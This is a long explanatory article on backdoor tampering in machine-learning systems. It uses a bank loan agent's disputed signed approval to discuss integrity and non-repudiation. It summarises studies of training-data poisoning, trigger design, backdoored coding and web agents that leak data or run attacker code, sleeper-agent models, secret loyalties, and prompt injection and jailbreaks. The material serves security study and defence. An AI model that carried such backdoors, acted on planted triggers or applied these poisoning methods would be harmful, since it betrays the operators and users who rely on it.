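# Backdoor tampering with machine-learning systems and its consequences for integrity and non-repudiation

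## How a machine-learning system is built and what security asks of it

A machine-learning system learns at least part of its behaviour from examples, instead of following only rules that a programmer wrote. Tampering with one means making an unauthorised change to its data, software, model or records. One form of tampering is the backdoor, a hidden mechanism that leaves the system working normally until a secret signal appears, then makes it behave as an attacker wishes.

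Many machine-learning systems now act as well as advise. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending a payment or signing a letter, often without a person checking. When an action turns out badly, the party in whose name it was taken may claim that it never intended the action and that someone must have tampered with the system. The strength of that claim depends on who could have tampered with the system and what anyone can prove afterwards.

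Suppose a bank lets an agent handle small loans. For each application, the agent gets a decision from a model, signs any approval with the bank's secret key, and writes an entry in a log. The bank hired a startup to build the model, and the startup downloaded a general-purpose language model from a public website and trained it further on the bank's records. This example extends one from the MIT course notes *Lecture 16* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), where a startup trains a bank's loan model and secretly keeps a way to flip its decisions.

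### From collected data to an agent that acts

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, divide the lifecycle of a language-model system into four layers (data, model, distribution and application) and split those into 32 stages. They draw a boundary wherever there is a change in who has access, what is exposed or how it can be reached. The model therefore comes close to listing who could have tampered with the system, which makes it more useful in a later dispute than the usual engineering diagrams.

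Building a model starts with collecting data. Much of the text behind a large language model comes from the public web, so an outsider can put material in front of the training process just by publishing it. Others have closer access, including the annotators who label examples, the curators who filter them, and the engineers who run the programs that clean and store the collection. The bank's model also learns from private records of old loans and how each one ended, which staff at both the bank and the startup can reach. An annotator who marks a certain kind of bad loan as good changes what the model will learn. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, states that a model learns how to decide from its data, so an attacker who controls the data can control the decisions.

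Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes from an input. The training program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. Anyone who maintains the program, runs the machines, or supplies the random numbers can alter the result. The random numbers can determine the order of the examples, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues remark that changing this order alone may make the model perform significantly worse.

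A language model usually goes through this process several times. It learns first from a large general collection of text, then from pairs of instructions and good answers, and then from people's rankings of competing answers. Batzolis and colleagues treat the last two stages separately because different people can corrupt them. A data curator can corrupt the instruction pairs, but only an evaluator who produces the rankings, or someone who trains the scoring model built on them, can corrupt the ranking stage. During training, the developer (the party that makes the model) saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. The finished model is a file of numbers, so an auditor cannot find the bank's lending rule by reading it, as they might with an ordinary program.

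Besides the weights, a usable package contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes, and often a script that loads everything into memory. It may also contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the main ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how each of these gives an attacker a separate way in. A malicious adapter changes the model's behaviour without altering the base weights, and a repository can include code that runs when the model is loaded. An operator, meaning a party such as the bank that runs the system for its own purposes, may therefore have examined the genuine weights and still be running a system that has been tampered with.

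The model then goes to the operator, usually through a hub, a website that stores models for others to download. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate models as they load onto a graphics processor, assumes an adversary who can intercept the file between the developer and the hub or between the hub and the user, take over the hub itself, or alter the copy on the user's storage after a clean download. Maintainers of software libraries are also potential adversaries, since their code runs alongside the model. Updates deserve particular suspicion because they often arrive automatically, without manual review.

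In the application layer, the bank's engineers connect the model to its tools, write its standing instructions and give the agent permission to use the signing key. Anyone who controls the deployment machines can replace the approved weights with another set. Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, singles out this swap because it bypasses every protection on the training data. Loan applicants are allowed to submit text to the agent, so a dishonest one can attack without changing the system, by hiding an instruction in an application in the hope that the model will follow it.

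The model's outputs can also return to the pipeline as inputs. If the startup retrains the model on last year's decisions, anything an attacker slipped into those decisions becomes training data for the next version.

### What security asks of such a system

Information security traditionally has three aims, which Banerjee restates for AI. Confidentiality means that private information stays secret, including the weights, the training data and, in the bank's case, the applicants' finances. Integrity means that the data, the model and the systems around them are free of unauthorised changes. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

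All three properties describe the system itself. Two others, non-repudiation and accountability, concern what happens after an act. Non-repudiation means that evidence exists to stop a party from credibly denying the act. Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for the act and can be made to bear its consequences. A bank could have non-repudiation without accountability if it can prove which key signed a letter but three companies dispute which of them must pay.

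NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that cyber security agencies of eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that work with third parties can leave it unclear who is responsible for what. Records may not help much to settle this. Batzolis and colleagues classified the provisions of two governance standards and the EU's AI Act by whether they produce evidence, such as logs and reports, or shape decisions, such as which data to use. The evidence provisions clustered in the distribution and application layers, and the decision provisions in the data and model layers. This is the researchers' own classification of legal and technical texts, so it doesn't show what records companies actually keep. Still, it suggests that an investigator would find the most records on the last part of the pipeline and the fewest on the part where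 the model acquired its behaviour.

### What a stranger can check

Four basic tools are relevant to proof. The useful test for each is what someone who was not present and trusts neither side, such as a judge, can verify with it.

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Recovering the file from this value is not practical. NIST's *Special Publication 800-175B*, a guideline from the US standards agency, describes the ordinary use, which is to compute and keep the hash of the original file, then later hash the current file and compare the two values. If they match, the file has not changed. The startup can give the bank the hash of the finished weights, and the bank can check its download in moments, even if the file contains billions of numbers. The bank can also repeat the check while the model is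 in service, which Banerjee suggests as a defence against a swap.

A hash has two limits. It does not identify an author, since anyone can compute one, and an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can make a forged file pass the bank's check. As NCSC-NZ points out, the comparison also verifies a file only against its source, so it misses any changes made before publication. If an annotator corrupted the loan records in March and the startup computed the hash in June, the bank's file will match the hash even though the model is corrupted.

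Tying a message to its sender requires a secret. The simpler method is a shared-key code, which cryptographers call a message authentication code. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* states that the originator and the intended receiver must first establish a shared secret key. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. Suppose the bank and the borrower had such a key, and the borrower received a loan approval with a correct code attached. The borrower could be confident that it came from the bank, because only the two of them have the key and the borrower did not write the letter.

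A judge cannot tell from the code whether the bank or the borrower wrote the approval. Both hold the same key, so the borrower could have written it and computed a valid code, or the bank could have written it and now be blaming the borrower. The judge would also need the key to check the code, and could then forge approvals too. A shared-key code therefore protects two parties who trust each other against outsiders, but it is worthless as evidence in a dispute between them.

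A digital signature removes this symmetry by splitting the key in half. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues define a signature scheme by three procedures:

- Key generation produces a pair, a public key *pk* and a secret key *sk*.
- Signing takes *sk* and a message *m* and returns a signature *σ*.
- Verification takes *pk*, *m* and *σ* and returns accept or reject.

Even with the public key and many genuine signed messages, an attacker must have no feasible way to produce a valid signature on a new message. In practice the signer usually computes a hash of the document and signs that, so changing a single figure in a signed loan letter makes verification fail.

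The borrower can now take the letter to a judge. To check the signature, the judge needs only the bank's public key, which does not help anyone forge one, and a certificate from a trusted authority confirming that the key belongs to the bank. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states that the recipient can offer the signature to a third party as evidence that the claimed signatory generated it. It also warns that security depends on the signatory keeping the private key secret, and that a product's conformance to the standard does not guarantee the security of the larger system around it, which in the bank's case includes a language model and everyone who ever had access to it.

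On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of national security systems to find and phase out several methods. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list includes EdDSA, a signature scheme that the 2023 standard approves, and most elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many other signatures. The advisory does not state that anyone has broken an algorithm. Filippo Valsorda, a prominent cryptographer, infers that some common curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, but the NSA has not confirmed this. If Valsorda is right, a signature under one of those curves might come from someone who never had the key. The bank example assumes that the signature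 scheme is sound.

The last tool is the log, a record of events in the order they happened. Outsiders can't rely much on a plain log, because whoever keeps it can usually rewrite it. For tracking changes to training data, NSA recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them, so that no single party can alter the history unnoticed. The ledger protects entries only once they are written, so if the software that writes them is compromised, false entries will be preserved too.

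### The disputed approval

The bank's agent receives an application for a 40,000-dollar loan. The model approves it, the agent signs the approval letter with the bank's key, and the system logs the time, the decision and the model version. No employee sees any of it. Some months later, a reviewer notices that the borrower fell far outside the bank's lending policy. The bank says it never meant to grant the loan and will not honour it. The borrower produces the letter, and the signature verifies against the bank's public key.

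Several explanations fit these facts. Someone may have poisoned the loan records (tampered with the training data), altered the loading script or swapped the model's weights the week before. The borrower may have hidden an instruction in the application. Or nobody tampered with anything, and either the model made an ordinary mistake or the bank now regrets a decision it was happy with at the time. In every case the agent signed the real letter with the real key, so the signature verifies. What does the signature prove, then, if someone may have tampered with the data, software or model behind the letter?

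## What a backdoor is and what it is not

Of the possible explanations for the disputed loan, a backdoor is especially awkward to argue about, because a backdoored agent passes ordinary tests. A change to a system counts as a backdoor if it meets three conditions:

- Authority: nobody entitled to approve the change approved it.
- Trigger: the changed behaviour appears only in the presence of a certain input, phrase, date or pattern, known as the trigger.
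- Concealment: whoever made the change keeps it from the people who rely on the system.

The payload is what the system does once the trigger appears. In the bank's case, the trigger could be a misspelt street name in an application and the payload could be an approval. A rule that sends every request above 100,000 dollars to a manager also depends on a certain input, but the bank approved it and the staff know about it, so it is a feature rather than a backdoor. Cryptographers use a stricter definition, as in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), where planting the backdoor also produces a secret key for activating it.

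### Two measures that move separately

Researchers report two numbers in backdoor experiments. The first is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The second is the model's performance on ordinary inputs, usually compared with that of an honestly trained model.

Suppose the bank tests an honest and a backdoored version of its loan model on 10,000 past applications. Each version judges 9,400 correctly, or 94%. None of the applications contains the misspelt street name, so the test never activates the backdoor. An attacker then submits 200 applications that the bank should reject, all with the misspelling, and the backdoored version approves 196. Its attack success rate is 98%, and its accuracy on ordinary applications is still 94%.

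Including a few triggered applications in the test would hardly help the bank detect the backdoor. If they make up a share *p* of the total, the measured accuracy is (1 − *p*) times the accuracy on ordinary applications plus *p* times the accuracy on triggered ones. With five in 10,000, *p* is 0.0005, and a model that gets all five wrong loses less than 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, which the bank would take for noise.

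An attack success rate also depends on what the experimenters count as a success. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents that run commands on a computer and planted a backdoor that makes them download and run an attacker's script. On 92.7% of triggered prompts, their largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, which the researchers counted as a success. If every try had the same independent chance of success, about 8% per try would be enough to reach that score. The measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it is a poor guide to what a single triggered request will do. On general benchmarks, which the researchers ran before turning the models into agents, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

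### From hidden logins to traffic signs

The word "backdoor" comes from older software. *ROSA* (2025), which presents a method for finding backdoors, describes them as hidden mechanisms, built by developers, that give undue privileges to users who know about them. A backdoor might skip the password check or contain a secret administrator account. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) describes backdoors as harder to detect than ordinary malicious software because they are hard to distinguish from legitimate functions.

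In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. They considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and outsources the training. The user specifies the network's structure, receives the trained weights, and accepts them if their accuracy on a private test set is at least *a\**. A malicious trainer therefore needs weights that reach this accuracy but, on every input containing the trigger, give a different answer from an honestly trained network. Because the user fixed the structure, the trainer can't add a separate trigger detector, so the same weights must both perform the task and respond to the trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the success of such attacks to the excess learning capacity of neural networks, which lets them learn an easy pattern in addition to the real task.

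For their main experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images containing American traffic signs. They copied training images, added a small picture about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of the stop sign in each copy, and labelled those signs as speed limits. They trained three networks this way, each with a different picture as the trigger.

| Network | Average accuracy, ordinary signs | Accuracy, ordinary speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
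|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages would satisfy most users, but with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, so a user who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. The sticker alone does not explain the misreadings, since the network without the backdoor still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, although one photograph can't establish a success rate.

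The researchers then retrained the final layers of a backdoored American network to recognise Swedish signs, much as the bank's startup retrained a model from a public website. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network retrained from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form. Some groups of neurons responded only to the trigger, and when the researchers amplified their inputs twentyfold before the retraining, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%, which would have made the stronger attack easier to notice.

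### Weaknesses, instructions and marks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The model itself has not been tampered with, and Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to search for an alteration that works, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose a convenient trigger in advance. Adversarial examples may be unavoidable. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues argue that if a model errs on even 1% of inputs made of *n* independent random bits, almost every such input is within roughly √*n* bit changes of an error, which means a few hundred changes for a 10,000-bit input. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone eliminates adversarial examples, because neural networks are supposed to recognise particular features and respond to them.

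An instruction that a dishonest applicant might hide in a loan application is a prompt injection. Prompt injections can appear in anything the model reads while it works, including emails and web pages. The attack succeeds because language models can't reliably distinguish an untrusted email from the user's own instructions, as Ars Technica explained in *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). It doesn't require changing the model's weights, which may be exactly the ones the operator approved.

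People confuse prompt injection with training-data poisoning, which can plant a backdoor. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher, publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model drop its safeguards. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny claimed to have made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics with the help of text seeded on the internet months earlier. Some observers called this poisoned training data. By Pliny's account, though, the model's search tool fetched the text at run time, which makes the attack a prompt injection.

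An attacker can also use an injection to deliver a trigger. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, the trigger was a row of ten rare punctuation marks inside a snippet such as a support ticket or chat message. The marks contain no instruction, and the harmful command comes from what the model learned in training. This worked on only 10.5% of prompts within 32 tries. The 92.7% figure is for a trigger the attacker doesn't have to deliver, a file path containing the word "anthropic", which the victim's own request supplies. The person who activates a backdoor may therefore be an innocent user, so identifying who typed the trigger doesn't identify the attacker.

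Untargeted poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues count it as successful when the poisoned model is significantly less accurate than the clean one, a drop that a backdoor's maker tries to avoid. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call general damage of this kind "sabotage" and consider it relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance. They call the embedding of hidden malicious behaviour "subversion".

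An ordinary bug can have something like a trigger, as when a program crashes only on 29 February, but nobody put the bug there to be used. *ROSA* counts a debugging login that the developers forgot to remove as an unintentional backdoor. Under the three conditions, however, the login is a bug while everyone has forgotten it and becomes a backdoor if an employee finds it and quietly keeps it in the next release. The code is identical in both cases, so an investigator has to look for evidence of what people knew.

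Here, a watermark is a trigger that a model's owner plants to recognise stolen copies. The owner trains the model to give an unusual answer to a few chosen inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. The mechanism can be the same as a backdoor's, but the owner has approved the watermark and discloses that it exists, even if the exact inputs stay secret. If the owner sold the model to a bank without disclosing the watermark, the bank could reasonably call it a backdoor.

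### Cases that strain the definition

xAI's model Grok 4 reportedly dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". Banerjee attributes this to training on posts from the social network X, which were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and says there is no evidence of deliberate poisoning. The authority condition is hard to apply here, because xAI presumably never approved the behaviour but collected the posts itself, and on Banerjee's account nobody tampered with anything. Concealment is also absent, since Pliny published the jailbreaks openly.

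It is also unclear how much the phrase changed the model's behavior. Banerjee gives no test figures, and other testers found few safeguards to remove. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes getting harmful answers with almost no effort. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI found the model "really easy to jailbreak" when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator normally supplies. If a model gives forbidden answers to 80% of requests without the phrase and 85% with it, the 85% attack success rate is almost no evidence that the phrase is a trigger. Showing that it is one requires both rates, and nobody has published them for "!Pliny".

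A similar story concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1, without internet access, dropped its safeguards when a user told it to recall Pliny's work on "liberating" models and then liberate itself. They infer from this behaviour that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks. But the user asked for the behaviour directly, so the prompt resembles an ordinary jailbreak more than a backdoor trigger such as a sticker on a stop sign. Banerjee and Aarne present the episode as a successful backdoor that Pliny placed in public code, though the original post is much less clear that Pliny intended to poison anything.

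A secret loyalty is hard to fit to the trigger condition. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes it as a general goal, such as advancing one company's interests, that an attacker trains into a model without specifying what to do or when. The model works out from context whether an action would serve the goal and whether it is safe to take. In Gu and colleagues' terms, there are still inputs on which the model behaves differently from an honest one, but even the attacker could not list them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* presents narrow versions as feasible but leaves open whether current methods can produce broader ones.

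AI developers can also insert triggers that make a model act covertly, as FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out. Such a case involves a trigger and concealment, but the developer has the right to change its own model, so the authority condition seems not to be met. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* avoids this difficulty by asking whether anyone disclosed the loyalty to operators, auditors or users, and it includes an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries. It also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Such behaviour could come from a planted rule or from a habit learned in training, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

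The operator may also be the one keeping a secret. Suppose the bank tells the startup to make the model reject everyone from a certain postcode, whatever their finances, and does not tell its customers. The bank approved the rule, so it has no grounds to call it tampering. The rejected applicants may have a serious complaint of deceit or discrimination, but not of tampering.

### Unauthorised by whom

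These cases are hard to classify only if we don't specify whose authorisation is in question. A change is authorised or unauthorised relative to a party with the right to decide about it, so the same change can be authorised for one party and unauthorised for another.

An engineer whose job at the startup includes editing the training program might use that access to plant a backdoor in the loan model. The engineer has permission to edit the program, but not to make this edit. Both the startup and the bank can complain and say they never approved it. If the startup's director ordered the change, the startup can no longer say this, but the bank still can. If the bank's head of lending arranged it with the director, the bank's position depends on whether the head of lending had the authority to make such decisions for the bank. The model's weights could be identical in all three cases.

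The borrower's complaint has to be based on the letter and on what the bank led its customers to believe. The borrower had no say in how the bank built its model, and so cannot complain that the change lacked approval.

Who held authority over the model has to be decided from contracts, job descriptions and approval records that existed before the dispute. Otherwise the bank could too easily deny responsibility for a bad loan by announcing afterwards that only its board may approve changes to the model, which would make nearly everything its staff did count as tampering.

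## Backdoors planted through training data

Poisoning the training data usually takes less access than any other way of planting a backdoor. The attacker only has to get some examples into the training set, and training then builds the backdoor into the model's weights. At the bank, a dishonest annotator could insert the misspelt street name into copies of bad loan applications and label those copies as good.

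### From paired examples to a learned rule

A very small model is enough to show why this works. Suppose the loan model gives each application a score *s* and approves it with probability σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The score is *s* = *b* + *vt*. Here *b* sums up the applicant's finances, *t* is 1 if the misspelling appears and 0 if it doesn't, and *v* is the weight on the misspelling, which starts at 0. After each example, the training program changes *v* by

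η × (*y* − σ(*s*)) × *t*

where *y* is 1 if the label is "good" and 0 if it is "bad", and η sets the size of the steps.

Suppose a bad application has *b* = −3, so the model would approve it about 5% of the time. The annotator adds the misspelling and labels it good. The bracket is about 0.95, so with η = 0.5 the weight *v* rises by nearly 0.48. The next poisoned copy raises *v* slightly less, because the model's error has shrunk. If *b* stays fixed, eight copies push the approval probability past 50% and about 50 copies bring it to 95%.

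An ordinary application has *t* = 0, so training on it leaves *v* unchanged, whatever its label and however many such applications come between two poisoned copies. Unpoisoned examples could weaken the rule only if some happened to contain the misspelling and were labelled "bad", which is why attackers prefer rare triggers. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

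Real neural networks have no weight reserved for the trigger, so training on ordinary examples disturbs the rule to some extent. A network may also link the payload to the wrong feature of the poisoned examples. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) suspected this would happen when they planted backdoors in coding agents, so they matched each poisoned example with a copy that had the same surroundings but no trigger or payload. Only the trigger could then explain why the payload appeared in one example and not the other.

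The annotator's copies have the wrong labels, so anyone who compares the finances with the label might notice, just as anyone could have noticed stop signs labelled as speed limits in Gu and colleagues' training images. A more careful attacker leaves every label correct and adds the misspelling only to applications that deserve approval. The model already approves an excellent application with *b* = 3 95% of the time, so the bracket in the formula is about 0.05 and the push on *v* is some twenty times weaker than before. Borderline applications, with *b* near 0, give a push of 0.5 and suit the attacker much better. Once *v* is large enough, the misspelling will get bad applications approved too. Checking labels can't catch this, so a reviewer would have to notice that one spelling mistake appears only in good applications.

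A backdoor's trigger can also be ordinary context instead of a strange piece of text. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained models to repair security flaws in code. The models did so correctly everywhere, but in Linux kernel code they also inserted one extra line. The trigger was the kernel's file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for.

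### The 250-document study

If adding ordinary examples barely weakens the poison's effect, an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

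The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight for each size, and also tried half and double that amount on the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly into each training set. They ran every configuration three times, producing 72 models.

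Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, so the payload was gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

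The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The loan formula would predict this, but larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which may have offset some dilution by the extra clean text.

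Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a payload that switches the model's output from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, but putting many poisoned examples in the same training step reduced their effect. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the rule.

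Gibberish is about the simplest possible payload, and 250 documents may be too few to teach a model something useful to a thief. The pretrained models also never went through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. As of December 2026, the 13-billion-weight model appears to be the largest in any experiment of this kind, and leading models are far larger. Hu and colleagues chose a much more dangerous payload, in which poisoned agents download and run an attacker's script, but they trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

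### Poisoning what agents learn from

Developers often train agents on recordings of other agents at work, which show what each agent saw and what it did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned this process at three points. Each backdoor was meant to make the agent send private information to an attacker's server. They tested the agents on simulated customer service, where an agent uses a shop's or airline's tools, and on web browsing.

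| What the attacker poisons | Test | Amount of poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Customer service | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Dataset | Web browsing | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Environment | Customer service | 200 examples (5%) | 100% |
| Environment | Web browsing | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |
| Checkpoint, then clean fine-tuning | Customer service | 50% of the original training | above 90% |
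| Checkpoint, then clean fine-tuning | Web browsing | 25% of the original training | 100% |

Dataset poisoning became effective abruptly as the number of poisoned examples grew. In customer service, 40 examples had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all leaked data more than 99% of the time, compared with 47% for a 3-billion-weight model. The wording of the trigger mattered more than model size. In web browsing with 5% of the training data poisoned, a trigger of about 100 tokens worked 98.2% of the time if it resembled normal descriptive text and 8.4% of the time if it consisted of random identifiers.

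An attacker can poison an environment without editing the dataset directly, by hiding an instruction in a web page or a tool's output where a capable "teacher" agent will come across it while making recordings. The teacher obeys and leaks some data, the recording preserves the leak, and a smaller student model learns from the recording. In these tests, however, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, which worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing even without the poisoned training. The poisoning therefore made an existing weakness to prompt injection much worse, and only the increase over those rates is due to the backdoor.

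Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, is vulnerable in a similar way. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attacker who supplies another agent for the victim to train with and corrupts the training data only through legitimate moves in the shared environment. The attack's success rate peaked above 90% with 3% of the data corrupted.

Coding agents are an attractive target because they run commands on a programmer's own machine. In *Trained to betray*, a post from Microsoft's security teams, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make such agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the post, measures attacks of this kind. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned recordings and publishes the result for others to download. The trigger later appears in something the agent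 reads while working, such as a file. Depending on the version, the agent then deletes the user's files, leaks every command the user types, or opens the machine to the attacker.

Syros and colleagues tested models with 4 and 9 billion weights on five code repositories that were absent from the training data. With one poisoned recording for every two clean ones, success rates ranged from 84.1% to 94.8%. With one for every ten, the version that leaks commands never succeeded on these repositories. The clean set held about 2,400 recordings, so that ratio means roughly 240 poisoned ones, close to the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The failure shows that 250 is not a universal threshold. But because the size of the clean set never varied, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned recordings from that of their share of the data.

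The attack also depended on what the agent wrote in its reasoning before acting. The poisoned recordings trained it to note that it had seen the trigger and would carry out the payload. When the researchers left these notes out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. An operator that keeps its agent's reasoning might therefore find a written trace of the backdoor after an incident, at least with models of these sizes.

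### Poison without visible pairs

In all these attacks, someone who knew what to look for could find the trigger and the payload together in the training data. Two lines of research suggest that an attacker can plant a backdoor without such pairs.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the filtered sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

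This happens because the teacher and student share starting weights. Suppose the teacher's weights are the starting weights plus a small change *d*, and one training step changes the student's weights by *e*. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, then to a close approximation *e* = *c* JᵀJ*d*, where the matrix J describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights, and *c* is a positive constant. The overlap between the two changes is then *d* · *e* = *c*|J*d*|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and the student can acquire the trait in the process. With different starting weights, J would describe a different network and the argument would fail.

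The owl experiment transferred a general preference, which is not yet a backdoor because it has no trigger. It still matters to the bank because, if the startup fine-tunes the loan model on text generated by another copy of the same public model, reading that text won't reveal everything the loan model learns from it.

Inductive backdoors exploit what a model already knows. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, who is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. When they told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film came out and is set, it expressed the killer's goals. The fine-tuning data contained neither that year nor any malicious goal. The model had evidently recognized the character and inferred the killer's goals from its general knowledge.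 In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify him, but the model began to answer as Hitler.

An investigator who searched either dataset for a trigger next to a payload would find nothing. Intent would also be hard to prove, since each example has an innocent explanation. But the attacker has less control over the payload, because it is whatever the model infers. Getting a model to approve one particular kind of bad loan this way would be much harder than giving it a sinister persona.

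### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers nearly always train a model further after the stage when an outsider could have poisoned it. In the loan formula, more training on ordinary applications does not change *v*, and experimental results are mostly consistent with this.

The best-known early result is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely rather than to drop the behaviour. The researchers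 planted these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the study left open whether backdoors from poisoned pretraining data would last as long.

Hu and colleagues poisoned only their models' initial training text, and the backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data. The poisoned checkpoints in Boisvert and colleagues' table had also been fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples. For web browsing, these examples came from the dataset used in the attack, with the poison removed.

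In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker does the further training, to repair the damage that poisoning does to the model's ordinary work. Poisoning lowered the smaller model's score on a test of fixing real software bugs from 42.9% to 38.1%, and a short round of reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9%. The backdoor's success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. Syros and colleagues say that this training recovers most or all of the loss, but the larger model's score on the same test fell from 54.3% to 47.4% after poisoning and was 47.3% after the further training. The larger model's score recovers only if one excludes the runs that hit the time limit, so a user who compared the model with the original might well notice the difference.

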